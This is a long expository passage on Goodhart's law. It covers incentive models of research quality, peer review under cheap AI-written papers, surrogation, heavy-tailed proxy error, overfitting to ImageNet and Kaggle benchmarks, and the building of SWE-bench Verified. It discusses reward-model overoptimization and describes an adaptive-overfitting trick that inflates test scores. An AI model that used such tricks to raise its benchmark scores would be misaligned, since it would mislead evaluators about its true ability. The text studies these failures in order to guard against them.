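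The model is a better guide to the direction of change than to its speed. One laboratory dies per step, so each lives for about 100 steps, and the simulations ran for a million steps, or 10,000 lifetimes. Only one new laboratory in a hundred changes its effort, usually by about a point, so a fall from 75 to 1 needs dozens of successive changes. If a laboratory lasts thirty years, that would take many centuries, so selection by inheritance alone, at these settings, could not explain a decline within a few decades. Smaldino and McElreath meant the simulations as illustrations, and note that the decline would be faster if laboratories actively copied successful rivals.

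They also looked for historical evidence in 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences. Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size, and it depends heavily on how many people a study includes. For small effects it averaged 24 percent, so a typical study would miss a small real effect about three times out of four. Average power did not rise between 1960 and 2011, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen had published a much-cited warning in 1962. This supports the claim that guidelines alone achieve little. The record doesn't show the continuing decline that the model predicts, though something may have kept power from falling.

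### Incentives and the members' own aims

The laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model have no goals, so they cannot respond to incentives. Higginson and Munafò instead modelled research groups that choose their studies to maximize career success. According to *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility*, such groups do best if they spend most of their effort on novel results and run small studies with 10 to 40 percent power. *Reproducibility of science* (Eisner, 2018) quotes a further consequence of this behaviour, that half of the studies these groups publish would reach wrong conclusions. Deliberate choice and blind selection can thus lead to much the same literature, and nobody could tell from the published papers alone which had produced it.

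The same publication record often drives both channels. In a reply to John and colleagues, the biologist David Haig distinguishes bonuses from job interviews. An employer offers a bonus to motivate future work, whereas an interviewer tries to predict future work from what candidates can show. A department that hires by publication count may only want to predict candidates' future work. But once graduate students learn about the rule, it motivates them as a bonus would.

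Braganza's theory, which he calls proxyeconomics, combines selection with incentives and adds a motive that pulls the other way. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, sets out an early version of the model in detail. Imagine the proxy and the goal as two directions with an angle g between them. A laboratory's practice points in some direction θ, measured from the proxy, and its effort e is the length of the arrow. Then

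proxy output = e cos θ

goal output = e cos(g − θ).

If g is 45° and effort is 10, a practice aimed purely at the proxy yields 10 units of proxy and 7.1 of goal, while one aimed at the goal yields 7.1 of proxy and 10 of goal. At g = 90°, work aimed purely at the proxy contributes nothing to the goal, and at 135° it sets the goal back by 7.1 units.

A laboratory risks elimination if its proxy output falls below a threshold that depends on how the others perform, and copies of successful laboratories replace those eliminated. Each laboratory also chooses how hard to work by weighing the burden of effort against the benefit of staying above the threshold and the satisfaction of serving the goal. In the simulations, practices moved towards the proxy but stopped before they reached it. Where they stopped depended mainly on the angle and on how much the laboratories cared about the goal, while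 stronger competition mostly made them reach that point faster.

Fierce competition also led some talented laboratories with goal-directed practices to give up, because they could not reach the threshold with reasonable effort. In runs of 100 steps, goal output was highest when about 40 percent of laboratories were below the threshold, but proxy output was highest at about 60 percent, so an administrator who saw only the proxy would choose too much competition.

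Braganza suggests that this balance fits the flat record of statistical power better than a slide to the worst possible methods does. It does seem to, though a flat record is weak evidence for any particular cause. In another version of the model, laboratories could choose their practices as well as their effort. They settled almost immediately, about twice as far from pure proxy-seeking. But Braganza assumed that laboratories know how their work affects the goal and that competition never makes them care less about it.

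John and colleagues later generalized the theory to systems as different as brains and peacocks. They argue that selection and incentives both push a proxy away from its goal, without anyone having to intend it. The psychologist Bruce Burns objects in another reply that the problem often comes from conflicting goals. Dead rats might have worked well enough as a proxy in Hanoi if residents had wanted fewer rats as much as the officials did. Burns would therefore align people's goals rather than look for a better proxy. That advice is sensible where people respond to incentives, and Braganza's simulations support it. It would not have helped in Smaldino and McElreath's model, where effort collapsed even though the laboratories had no goals to align.

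A proxy can also be bad before anyone optimizes for it. In their reply, Kapeller and colleagues consider public impact, which universities increasingly use to judge research. Eugenicists had a huge audience in the 1920s, so a large audience was already a poor sign of benefit to society, and it would remain one even without a reward for publicity.

### Peer review when papers become cheap

AI tools have made it much easier to write a plausible paper. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models how this changes authors' incentives. Reviewers can verify only a fraction q of the claims they receive. If checking every claim would take twice as much work as reviewers can do, q is one half.

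An author divides one unit of effort between finding the truth, e, and making the paper look good, 1 − e. The expected score is

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e),

where f(e) is the return on truth-seeking and γ is how well polish works on reviewers who don't check. The author should keep shifting effort towards truth until one more bit of it earns no more than polish would, which happens when f′(e) = (1 − q)γ. If even the first bit of truth-seeking earns less than polish, the best choice is e = 0.

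For example, let f(e) = 2e − e², so f′(e) = 2 − 2e. If reviewers verify half of all claims (q = 1/2) and γ = 2, polish yields 1 per unit of effort and the author spends half the effort on truth (e = 1/2). If submissions double and reviewing capacity stays the same, q and e both fall to 1/4. If AI writing tools then double γ to 4, polish yields 3 per unit, while truth-seeking yields at most 2, so e falls to zero.

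You and colleagues also estimate how well scores would track value. They write a paper's score as U = V + (1 − q)X, where V is its true value and X is the error in an unverified judgment. If R is the variance of X divided by the variance of V, the correlation between score and value is

1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²R).

With q = 0.5 and R = 4, the formula gives a correlation of 0.71. But it treats every paper as half verified, whereas You and colleagues describe reviewers who fully check half of the papers and guess about the rest. In that case, the term (1 − q)² should be 1 − q, which lowers the correlation to 0.58. This correction strengthens their case that reviewers need more capacity to verify.

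You and colleagues conclude that collapse is the default outcome if claims keep multiplying and checking capacity does not grow. They recommend that AI tools check evidence instead of imitating reviewers' scores. Their argument is theoretical and assumes that authors care only about the score. In the example, when reviewers verify half of the claims and γ is 4, such an author devotes no effort to truth-seeking. An author who also gets 0.5 units of satisfaction per unit of truth-seeking devotes a quarter of the available effort to it. As in Braganza's model, a modest attachment to the aim can prevent a complete collapse.

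### Internalization

That protection disappears with surrogation, when people stop distinguishing the aim from the score. For example, a manager told to raise customer satisfaction may start to think the survey score is customer satisfaction. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler coined the term in "Lost in Translation" (2012). In their experiments, people acting as managers tended to decide as if a measure were the strategy it stood for, even when their decisions worked against the strategy.

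Choi, Hecht and Tayler also found that paying people for the measure made surrogation worse, but less so when pay depended on several measures of the strategy instead of one. The tendency persisted when they removed the incentive, and even when maximizing the measure cost people money, so greed can't be the whole explanation. They propose that people replace a hard question with an easier one, often without noticing. If so, research aims should be especially vulnerable, since counting papers is much easier than judging how much someone has added to our understanding.

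Later experiments suggest how incentives and internalization reinforce each other. Jeremiah Bentley found in 2019 that people who distorted their decisions to raise a rewarded measure then changed their beliefs about how much the measure contributed to the real outcome. They may have done so to avoid the discomfort of acting against their own judgment. Letting them explain their decisions in writing reduced both the distortion and the surrogation. In 2021 Paul Black and colleagues reported that managers can surrogate on a measure merely because they see it, even when their pay doesn't depend on it.

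In a 2013 study, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers surrogated less if they had helped to select the strategy, but merely taking part in deliberations did not seem to have the same effect. Scientists who choose their own questions may therefore be less prone to surrogation than a doctoral student who joins a field where everyone already competes on the same benchmark. All of these experiments concern business decisions, and scientists may behave differently.

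The evidence from research itself is more indirect. In their reply to John and colleagues, Higgins and colleagues describe how psychologists use the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, a 36-item measure of social ability. The structure of its scores varies between samples, and half of the internal consistency estimates in a recent meta-analysis fell below the usual minimum. Researchers still compare total scores between populations as if they meant the same thing in each. Higgins and colleagues attribute this to "proxy pruning", in which researchers keep the evidence of validity that is easiest to read and neglect the rest. Either surrogation or haste would produce this behaviour.

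Braganza cites work suggesting that young scientists increasingly judge things by how competitive they are, at the expense of sociability. Braganza also cites a finding that journal impact factors, which reflect how often a journal's articles are cited, trigger a quick reward response in neuroscientists' brains. This indicates that neuroscientists want to publish in those journals, but they could want that without confusing the impact factor with quality.

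The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a similar process value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters an institution that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts reasoning from that version instead. Nguyen's examples include step counts and citation rates. The number is attractive because it is clear and easy to justify to others. But people ought to adjust their values in light of their own experience, and Nguyen argues that those who adopt an institution's metric leave that work to the institution. For example, a historian who starts out wanting to understand one village may end up wanting citations, a measure designed to compare thousands of researchers.

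In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but doubts that distortion by itself is the problem, since every proxy leaves something out and people may still make better decisions with one than without. Neth asks instead when maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes. That question is easier to settle, but value capture creates a further problem for a community, because people who have forgotten what a score was for are unlikely to notice when it stops serving that purpose.

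### How a community differs from a trained system

Much recent work on proxies concerns trained systems, AI models whose parameters a program automatically adjusts to raise a specified score. Braganza compares competition in society to the optimization pressure in machine learning and expects the same kinds of problem in both. The comparison is useful, but several differences between the two affect how far a proxy will drift from its aim.

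The pressure on a trained system is faster and more direct than the pressure on a research community. A training program typically works out which small change to each parameter would raise the score, makes the changes, and repeats this many times. Selection among laboratories acts on random changes, and only as careers succeed or fail. Researchers who respond to incentives are much quicker because they can foresee what will score well, but they may still wait months for a journal's decision. A community should therefore usually have more time to notice that a proxy is failing.

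A trained system also has a definite score at any moment, whereas members of a research community use several measures and argue about them. A mathematician may have few citations but strong letters from colleagues. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue in their reply that this diversity limits the damage from any single proxy. They recommend that people work apart for a time before combining their results, because constant communication makes groups more uniform. However, the measures are not independent. Kapeller and colleagues point out that large fields attract more researchers, who produce more citations, which raise the standing of the people and journals in those fields. Several measures may also neglect the same work. For example, hiring committees, funders and journals may all reward new positive results but not the work of checking them.

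Noticing a bad proxy is also much easier than replacing it. Unlike a training program, researchers can question the measure they are scored on, and they do so constantly. Yet psychologists discussed low statistical power for half a century without raising it. Braganza calls it lock-in when a proxy persists although most people in the system recognize its faults. One cause is that whoever abandons the proxy first can be put at a disadvantage. John and colleagues give the example of Princeton University, which tried to halt grade inflation on its own. Other universities did not follow, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it dropped the policy. A department that ignored publication counts could run a similar risk if its graduates had to apply to departments that still used those counts.

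Reform can also lead to what John and colleagues call a "proxy treadmill", in which evaluators raise the required score or add new criteria and candidates find new ways to meet them. In his reply, the biologist Keith Harris uses models of animal signals to argue that evaluators can ignore inflated signals if they can change what they look for much faster than candidates can inflate it. By his argument, inflated signals persist when evaluators are slow, and universities rarely rewrite their hiring criteria quickly.

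John and colleagues expect competition to limit bad proxies inside a company, because a firm that rewards the wrong things may go bankrupt. The social psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols replies that institutions with abstract goals, such as churches, can survive for centuries on an illusion of success. Research seems to fall between the two. A drug that doesn't work will probably fail in patients eventually, but no comparable event would expose a field that had stopped adding to anyone's understanding.

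The last difference is that a community's members partly share its aim. Neth discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that shows why this matters. Suppose that a proxy covers only some of the things we value and that all of them compete for the same resources. Pushing the proxy to its maximum then drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level. (Neth notes that Gao and colleagues saw a related pattern in 2023 when they trained AI systems on a simplified reward: beyond some point, more optimization made the true result worse.)

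Neth's numerical example about happiness and beauty also applies to a university department. Let x be the quantity of its papers and y their significance. The department's true success is x + y, and limited time means that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. The best balance is about 3.3 of each, for a total of 6.6. If the department maximizes quantity alone, x rises to 4.25, y falls to zero, and the total is only 4.25. If its members instead refuse to publish anything with a significance below 2, x is 4 and the total is 6. This recovers most of the loss and lowers the proxy, x, by only 0.25.

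Developers can build similar minimum standards into a training objective, but only for qualities they know how to specify, whereas researchers can uphold a standard that nobody has written down. But the department that refuses to publish insignificant papers scores 4, and its less scrupulous rival scores 4.25. If funders go by the score alone, the rival will get the money and train more of the next generation of researchers.

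## Regressional failure: the best-scoring work is partly lucky

When a hundred AI assistants compete on the same questions, part of the winner's score is usually luck, even if no team cheats. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four failures because nobody can avoid it while the proxy is inexact.

### How much of the winning score is luck

Write an assistant's score as

U = V + X,

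where V is its true value and X is an error independent of V. Let V and X both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now take an assistant with a score of 3. V and X are equally spread out and play the same role in the sum, so on average each contributes half of the 3. In general, the expected true value of an assistant with score U is U/2. If V and X have different variances, the rule becomes

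expected V = U × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of X),

so the noisier the score, the more we should discount it.

The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average. Scores vary with both true value and luck, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, and the top score among the hundred assistants averages about 3.5. On average, half of that is luck, which leaves a true value of about 1.8. The truly best assistant averages 2.5, so a funder who backs the top scorer gets on average about 0.7 less than the best assistant would have given.

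Choosing the top scorer is still the right decision, because the runner-up has an expected true value of only 1.5 and an assistant picked at random has 0. Selecting from a larger pool also helps. With 10,000 assistants instead of 100, the top score averages 5.4 and the winner's true value averages 2.7. But the winner's score tends to exceed its true value. A hospital that installs the winner of the hundred, which scored 3.5, should expect it to score about 1.8 on new questions, because luck with the old questions doesn't carry over. The hospital also shouldn't be too sure that it chose the better of the top two, since the winner is truly better than the runner-up only about 60 percent of the time.

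The advice to choose the top score assumes that all scores are equally noisy. Suppose a funder compares a small study that scores 3, with an error variance of 1, and a large study that scores 2, with an error variance of 0.1. The expected true values are 3/2 = 1.5 and 2/1.1 = 1.8, so the funder should prefer the large study, but a funder who looks only at scores will pick the small one. This is another reason small studies do well when researchers compete for striking results.

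### When stronger selection stops helping

These conclusions depend on how likely very large errors are (the tail of the error distribution). An error of ten standard deviations practically never happens under a normal distribution but is merely rare under some others. For instance, a scoring program might have a bug that occasionally gives a worthless entry an enormous score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze several kinds of tail, in most cases assuming that V and X are independent. They ask whether U and V are still correlated among the candidates with the highest scores. They call it the weak form of Goodhart's law when the correlation falls to zero, which makes further selection useless, and the strong form when the correlation becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful.

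To see the difference, let true values be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and consider three kinds of error. The first is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second is exponential with an average of 0.1, so each further increase of 0.1 in size makes an error 2.7 times rarer. The third follows a power law. Its smallest value is 0.1, and its probability density is proportional to x^−3.5, so an error twice as large is always about six times rarer, however large it already is. The average true value of the selected candidates is then as follows:

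| Candidates kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 11% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top 0.5% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Top 0.03% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Top 0.001% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

With mild selection, the three kinds of error give almost the same average. As selection gets stronger, the average rises slowly towards the maximum of 1 if the error is normal. With exponential error, it levels off at 0.90, which is the weak form. With power-law error, it falls almost all the way back to 0.50, the value of a random pick.

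The last result holds even though a better candidate always has a better chance of reaching any given score. To score above 3, a worthless candidate (V = 0) needs an error above 3, and a perfect one (V = 1) needs an error above 2. Under this power law, errors above a given level average 1.67 times that level. Among candidates who score above 3, the worthless ones therefore average 5 and the perfect ones average 1 + 3.33 = 4.33, so a higher score within this group is a sign of lower value.

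El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this to derive a rough warning. If the correlation between proxy and aim is ρ, selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule seems too cautious. In the power-law column above, the correlation is 0.89, which puts the limit at about the top half, but the average value keeps rising as selection narrows to about the top 11 percent.

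The tail of V's distribution matters too. If a few candidates are far more valuable than the rest, and large values of V are more common than equally large errors, then a very high score usually indicates a very good candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between score and V among the top scorers then approaches 1. Even when the error has the heavier tail, harm may appear only under extreme selection. In one of their examples, in which V also follows a power law, it appears only when someone selects about one candidate in four million, and few research fields choose from so many.

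Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give more general conditions. They too assume that V and X are independent, and they model selection as keeping every candidate above a threshold t. They prove two results about what happens as t rises:

- The expected true value grows without limit if V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and errors above t + 1 become a vanishing fraction of errors above t. Normal errors meet this condition. Exponential errors don't, because that fraction stays the same.
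- The expected true value falls back to the average of all candidates if V has a finite mean, X is "subexponential", and the tail of V is much lighter than that of X. Subexponential roughly means that when the sum of two errors is huge, one of them is nearly always responsible. For the last condition, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) must approach zero for some p above 1.

The word "catastrophic" in their title refers to the second case, though the result there is no worse than choosing at random.

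Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that measures true value V exactly for outstanding and terrible candidates, but adds a normal error with standard deviation 2 for mediocre ones (V between −1 and 1). The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V. Yet a score above 5 is more than 10,000 times as likely to come from a mediocre candidate with a lucky error as from an outstanding one. However high the threshold, the expected true value does not rise above the mediocre range. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. It is 1, because the better mediocre candidates need less luck, but their conclusion still holds.) El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, strong selection can make the expected true value fall without limit, even if the error averages zero and has the same variance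 for every candidate.

Some evidence suggests that dependence between error and value matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that score an AI system's answers roughly as people would, and found that their scores appeared light-tailed. Light tails should have made hard optimization safe, but Gao and colleagues had already found that optimizing hard for such scores can make the true result worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value are not independent.

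The tails of the error probably differ between research proxies. The percentage of correct answers on a large test is fairly safe, because its random error is close to normal and nobody can score above 100. Citation counts have no ceiling, and a paper can receive thousands of citations for reasons largely unrelated to its quality. A committee that picks the most cited researcher out of thousands should therefore worry more about luck than one that picks somebody from the top tenth.

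### Test sets that a whole field reused

Machine learning is a good place to measure regressional failure in a real community, because researchers can write new test questions and see how much lower models score on them than on the old ones. Researchers normally divide their data into a training set, from which a model learns, and a test set, which they use to measure how well it does on examples it hasn't seen. The standard textbook advice is to leave the test set unused until the end. In practice, researchers in many fields of machine learning competed for years on the same public test sets and adjusted their models according to the results.

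In *The reusable holdout*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2015) illustrates the danger of chance findings with a cartoon about jelly beans. Anyone who tests enough colours of jelly bean for a link with acne will eventually find a "significant" one. If none of twenty colours has a real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent threshold is 64 percent.

Researchers who use earlier scores to design their next attempt can exaggerate their results even faster. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and someone submits 100 sheets of random answers. The best sheet will get about 54 percent right. But if they reverse the answers on every sheet that scored below half, then answer each question by majority vote among the 100 sheets, the combined sheet will get about 60 percent right on this test and about 50 percent on any other. This is called adaptive overfitting,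 and researchers can do it unintentionally by keeping whichever changes happened to raise the score.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two of the most heavily used test sets. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 contains tiny images of ten kinds of thing, such as frogs and trucks. They built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr in about the same period as the originals. At least ten paid online workers judged whether each picture showed the object in question. Recht and colleagues then chose ten pictures per category, 10,000 in all, so that workers had accepted them about as often as the originals. The new CIFAR-10 test set had 2,000 images.

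They tested dozens of models from about a decade of research, and every one did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. This looks like regressional failure on a grand scale, but the pattern is wrong. If the top scores had been largely luck, the top models should have lost the most. In the earlier example, an assistant that scores 3 loses 1.5 on a retest, while one that scores 1 loses only 0.5. On the new images, the better models generally lost less. For ImageNet, the relationship was roughly

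new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so two models that had been 10 points apart were now about 11 points apart. For CIFAR-10 the slope was even steeper, at 1.69. AlexNet, an early neural network, had trailed the best ImageNet model by 26 points on the old images and trailed it by 28 on the new ones.

The order of the models hardly changed either, except among near-ties. The model that had been first on ImageNet came third, and the one that had been fourth, only 0.4 points behind, came first. We would expect this from a small amount of luck. The reordering doesn't matter to anyone who wants a good model, but it matters a great deal if a prize or job goes to whoever comes first.

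Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they instead chose the images that workers had accepted most often, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. They could not rule out that reuse of the old test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount, because a uniform drop would not change the models' order or the slope.

### A lucky selection inside the check itself

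The new ImageNet images were probably harder because Recht and colleagues had run into a regressional failure. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the problem to how Recht's team matched the new pictures to the old ones. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so the share who accepted it was a noisy measure of how easy it was to recognize. Most pictures in the Flickr pool were of lower quality than those in ImageNet, so a high acceptance rate was more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr picture than for an ImageNet picture with the same rate.

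Engstrom and colleagues compare this to two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of ordinary coins. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one ordinary coin in a thousand will show ten heads. If we match the piles by number of heads, those few ordinary coins look identical to the trick coins, and we can tell them apart only by flipping them again. In a simple model of the ImageNet case with ten workers per picture, 71 percent of the pictures in the new test set are as easy as intended and 29 percent are like the unfiltered pool. With forty workers, the 29 percent falls to 9 percent.

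Engstrom and colleagues therefore showed each picture to forty new workers. In the original experiment, workers had accepted the new pictures slightly more often than the old ones (73 versus 71 percent). The new workers accepted the new pictures less often than the old ones (81 versus 85 percent). After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, which leaves fairly little for overfitting to account for. Their result also shows that careful researchers can easily select on noise, even when checking for a closely related error.

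### Kaggle's hidden scores

Competitions on the website Kaggle allow a cleaner comparison, because nobody has to build a new test set. Kaggle divides each test set at random into a public and a private part, so neither part is systematically harder. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition and can adapt to them, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. A model that does much better on the public part has therefore probably overfitted to it.

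Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They focused on the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy. In most of these, the two scores differed by less than 2 points on average, and either was about equally likely to be higher. Of the five competitions with larger gaps, three had only 90 to 209 examples in the public or private part of the test data, one used brain recordings from just seven people, and one had not split its data properly at random.

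The best submissions had the most opportunity to overfit, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top tenth separately. In the four competitions with the most submissions, one of which had more than 35,000, the gaps for this group were at most about 1 point. Finer statistical tests suggested some overfitting, particularly among the top submissions, but its effect was small. The researchers chose not to study changes in rank, because contestants with nearly equal scores can change places by chance.

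More recently, van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately broke the textbook rule by tuning models' settings on the test set itself, using two image benchmarks and three language tasks. This produced a real increase in scores, though often a small one compared with other sources of noise. In many cases it led to exactly the same model as tuning on separate data, and the ranking of the models stayed essentially the same. That result assumes everyone tunes in the same way. A ranking could still mislead if some teams tried many more settings than others or deliberately reported only the best of many runs.

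### Why the luck stayed small

The formula for expected V explains much of this. Suppose the true accuracy of a hundred methods averages 80 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On a test with 10,000 examples, chance adds an error of about 0.4 points to each score. The variance of V is then 25 and that of X only 0.16, so the winner's score exaggerates its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. With 90 examples, the error is about 4.2 points and the exaggeration grows to roughly 7 points. This matches the Kaggle results, where tiny test sets accounted for most of the outliers. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend at least 10,000 examples.

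Some luck also affects all methods equally. If a test happens to contain many easy pictures, every model's score rises and the ranking stays the same. Recht and colleagues found that many CIFAR-10 models made the same mistakes, so much of the luck was probably shared.

Neither point explains why adaptive overfitting was so mild. Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons but have little evidence to choose between them. Researchers may pay attention only to results that beat the current record, so they learn much less from the test set than the contestant with the random answer sheets did. Or the usual training methods may produce a limited range of models, few of which do well on a particular test set without doing well in general.

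The evidence from image recognition and Kaggle is reassuring about fields with large test sets and large differences between methods, but many other fields have neither. A hiring committee that reads three papers by each candidate, or a grant panel with two reviewers per proposal, is in a situation much closer to the test with 90 examples.

### Hardt's account of benchmarks

In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." Researchers ignored the statistical rules for using a test set, yet the field made real progress. Hardt's explanation is that they mostly used benchmarks to compare models, and comparisons are much more robust than scores. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, but the ranking of models usually carries over, as it largely does between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.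 To test this further, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

On this account, a research community can tolerate regressional failure if it uses scores only to decide which method is better. The failure misleads researchers when they treat the score itself as a finding, for example by announcing that a model recognizes objects as well as people do because it scored higher than people on one test.

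Hardt doesn't think this defence still holds for large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can attempt almost any task. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he considered benchmarks fundamentally broken, though not beyond repair. The essay gives three reasons, none of them about luck, so larger test sets alone would not solve the problem.

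Nobody outside the developer knows what a language model was trained on. ImageNet-era researchers generally trained their models on the same images, but a language model may have been trained on a lot of material that resembles the test, or very little. A worse model can therefore rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt's remedy is to train all the models on the same task-specific data just before testing them.

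Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and we rank models by their average place. A comes first, with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two weak models that lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but place between them on the third. A drops from second to fourth on that task, its average becomes 2, and B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt draws on the long study of such reversals in voting theory and notes that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking is to irrelevant changes like this one.

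Finally, as models overtake the people who evaluate them, it becomes hard to find anyone who can mark their answers. Developers can use other models as judges, but these favour answers like their own. Statisticians can correct for that bias with a small number of reliable human judgments. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

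## Extremal failure: scores beyond the range where the proxy was checked

A larger test set reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if high scores no longer correlate with the aim. Researchers can check a proxy only on the work that exists at the time. In the field with the 500 questions, they checked only assistants that scored between 200 and 350, but the leading assistants now score above 450.

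### Two forms of extremal failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In the first, "model insufficiency", one relation holds at every score, but researchers have described it too simply. Suppose the percentage of users who come away with true beliefs is

V = 30U − 4U²,

where U is the score in hundreds. Between 200 and 350 points, V rises from 44 to 56 percent. Researchers who draw a straight line between those two results will conclude that every extra 100 points adds 8 percentage points. Within that range the line is never off by more than about 2 points, and with only a few assistants to compare, nobody would notice the bend. For a score of 500, the line predicts 68 percent. The true figure is 50 percent, the same as for an assistant that scores 250.

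In the second form, a "change in regime", the relation itself is different beyond some point a:

V = U + x if U ≤ a

V = U + y if U > a.

Sometimes a proxy fails at extreme values because of the instrument. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for, so storms with the same reading can do very different amounts of damage. In other cases the underlying relationship changes. For example, wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another way above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

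More data from the old range can help with the first form, because enough assistants between 200 and 350 would reveal the bend. It can't help with the second, because results from below a don't show what happens above it. Neither form requires an intervention, so a hospital that simply picks the top scorer among finished assistants can run into both.

### Two quantities inside a ball

Garrabrant illustrates extremal failure with two correlated quantities, U and V, that follow a bell-shaped distribution, except that no point can lie outside a ball around the centre. With two quantities the ball is a disc, and the restriction is

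U² + V² ≤ r².

The limit might represent a fixed budget of time or computing power. Let the correlation be 0.8, the standard deviations 1 and the radius r = 5. The average V at each value of U is then as follows:

| Score U | Average V inside the disc | Average V without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 4.9 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
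| 5 | 0 | 4.0 |

The average V rises with the score up to about 3.7, then falls because of the limit. The highest possible score, 5, uses up the whole budget and leaves V at 0. Anyone who samples enough points will eventually find one with a score close to 5.

The third column contains only regressional failure, so the top scorer is still the best choice. Inside the disc, however, someone who wants a high V should prefer a score of 3.7 to one of 4.9. U is exact and would be the same on a second test, so this isn't due to luck.

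An ordinary validation study would not reveal the problem either. Only about one point in 180,000 has a score above 4, so the correlation across all points stays close to 0.8. Someone who compares a few thousand candidates will correctly find that, among them, higher scores are better. Random draws are slow to reach scores above 4, but a field in which each team starts from the current record-holder could get there much faster.

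Garrabrant recommends choosing an option with a high score, but not one so high that it falls far outside the range where the proxy was checked. A single buyer could follow this advice more easily than a hundred competing teams could, because a team that stops at a score of 3.7 will lose the grant to one that goes on to 4.5.

### An answer key with mistakes

Now suppose 25 of the 500 questions have wrong answers in the key. This hardly mattered in the researchers' first trial, since 25 questions can't account for the gap between scores of 200 and 350. But an assistant that answers every question truthfully will score 475, or 95 percent. The only way to score higher is to give some of the key's wrong answers.

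An assistant that scores 485 must have matched the key on at least 10 of the flawed questions, so it gave at most 490 true answers. In general, for scores above 475,

true answers ≤ 975 − U,

and an assistant with a perfect 500 has told its users 25 falsehoods. Each extra point lowers the best achievable number of true answers by one.

The ranking can also be wrong below 475. An assistant that answers 460 of the sound questions correctly and repeats 12 of the key's mistakes scores 472, which beats a rival that answers 470 sound questions correctly and repeats none of the mistakes. This can happen even if the first assistant's team never saw the key. If the key's writer believed some popular myths, an assistant that learned the same myths from the internet will give the same wrong answers.

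### How SWE-bench Verified was built

SWE-bench, a widely used test of AI coding, followed a similar course. Researchers released the original version in 2023, with problems taken from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss its faults. Each problem is a real issue that someone had reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. An AI model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the other checks that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if all the tests pass.

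*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains why OpenAI revised the test. Many problems were close to impossible. In one, a solution passed only if it issued a warning in the exact words that the human programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model never saw. OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 problems, with three developers reviewing each, and dropped a problem if any of the three found a serious fault. This removed 68.3 percent of the problems, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest.

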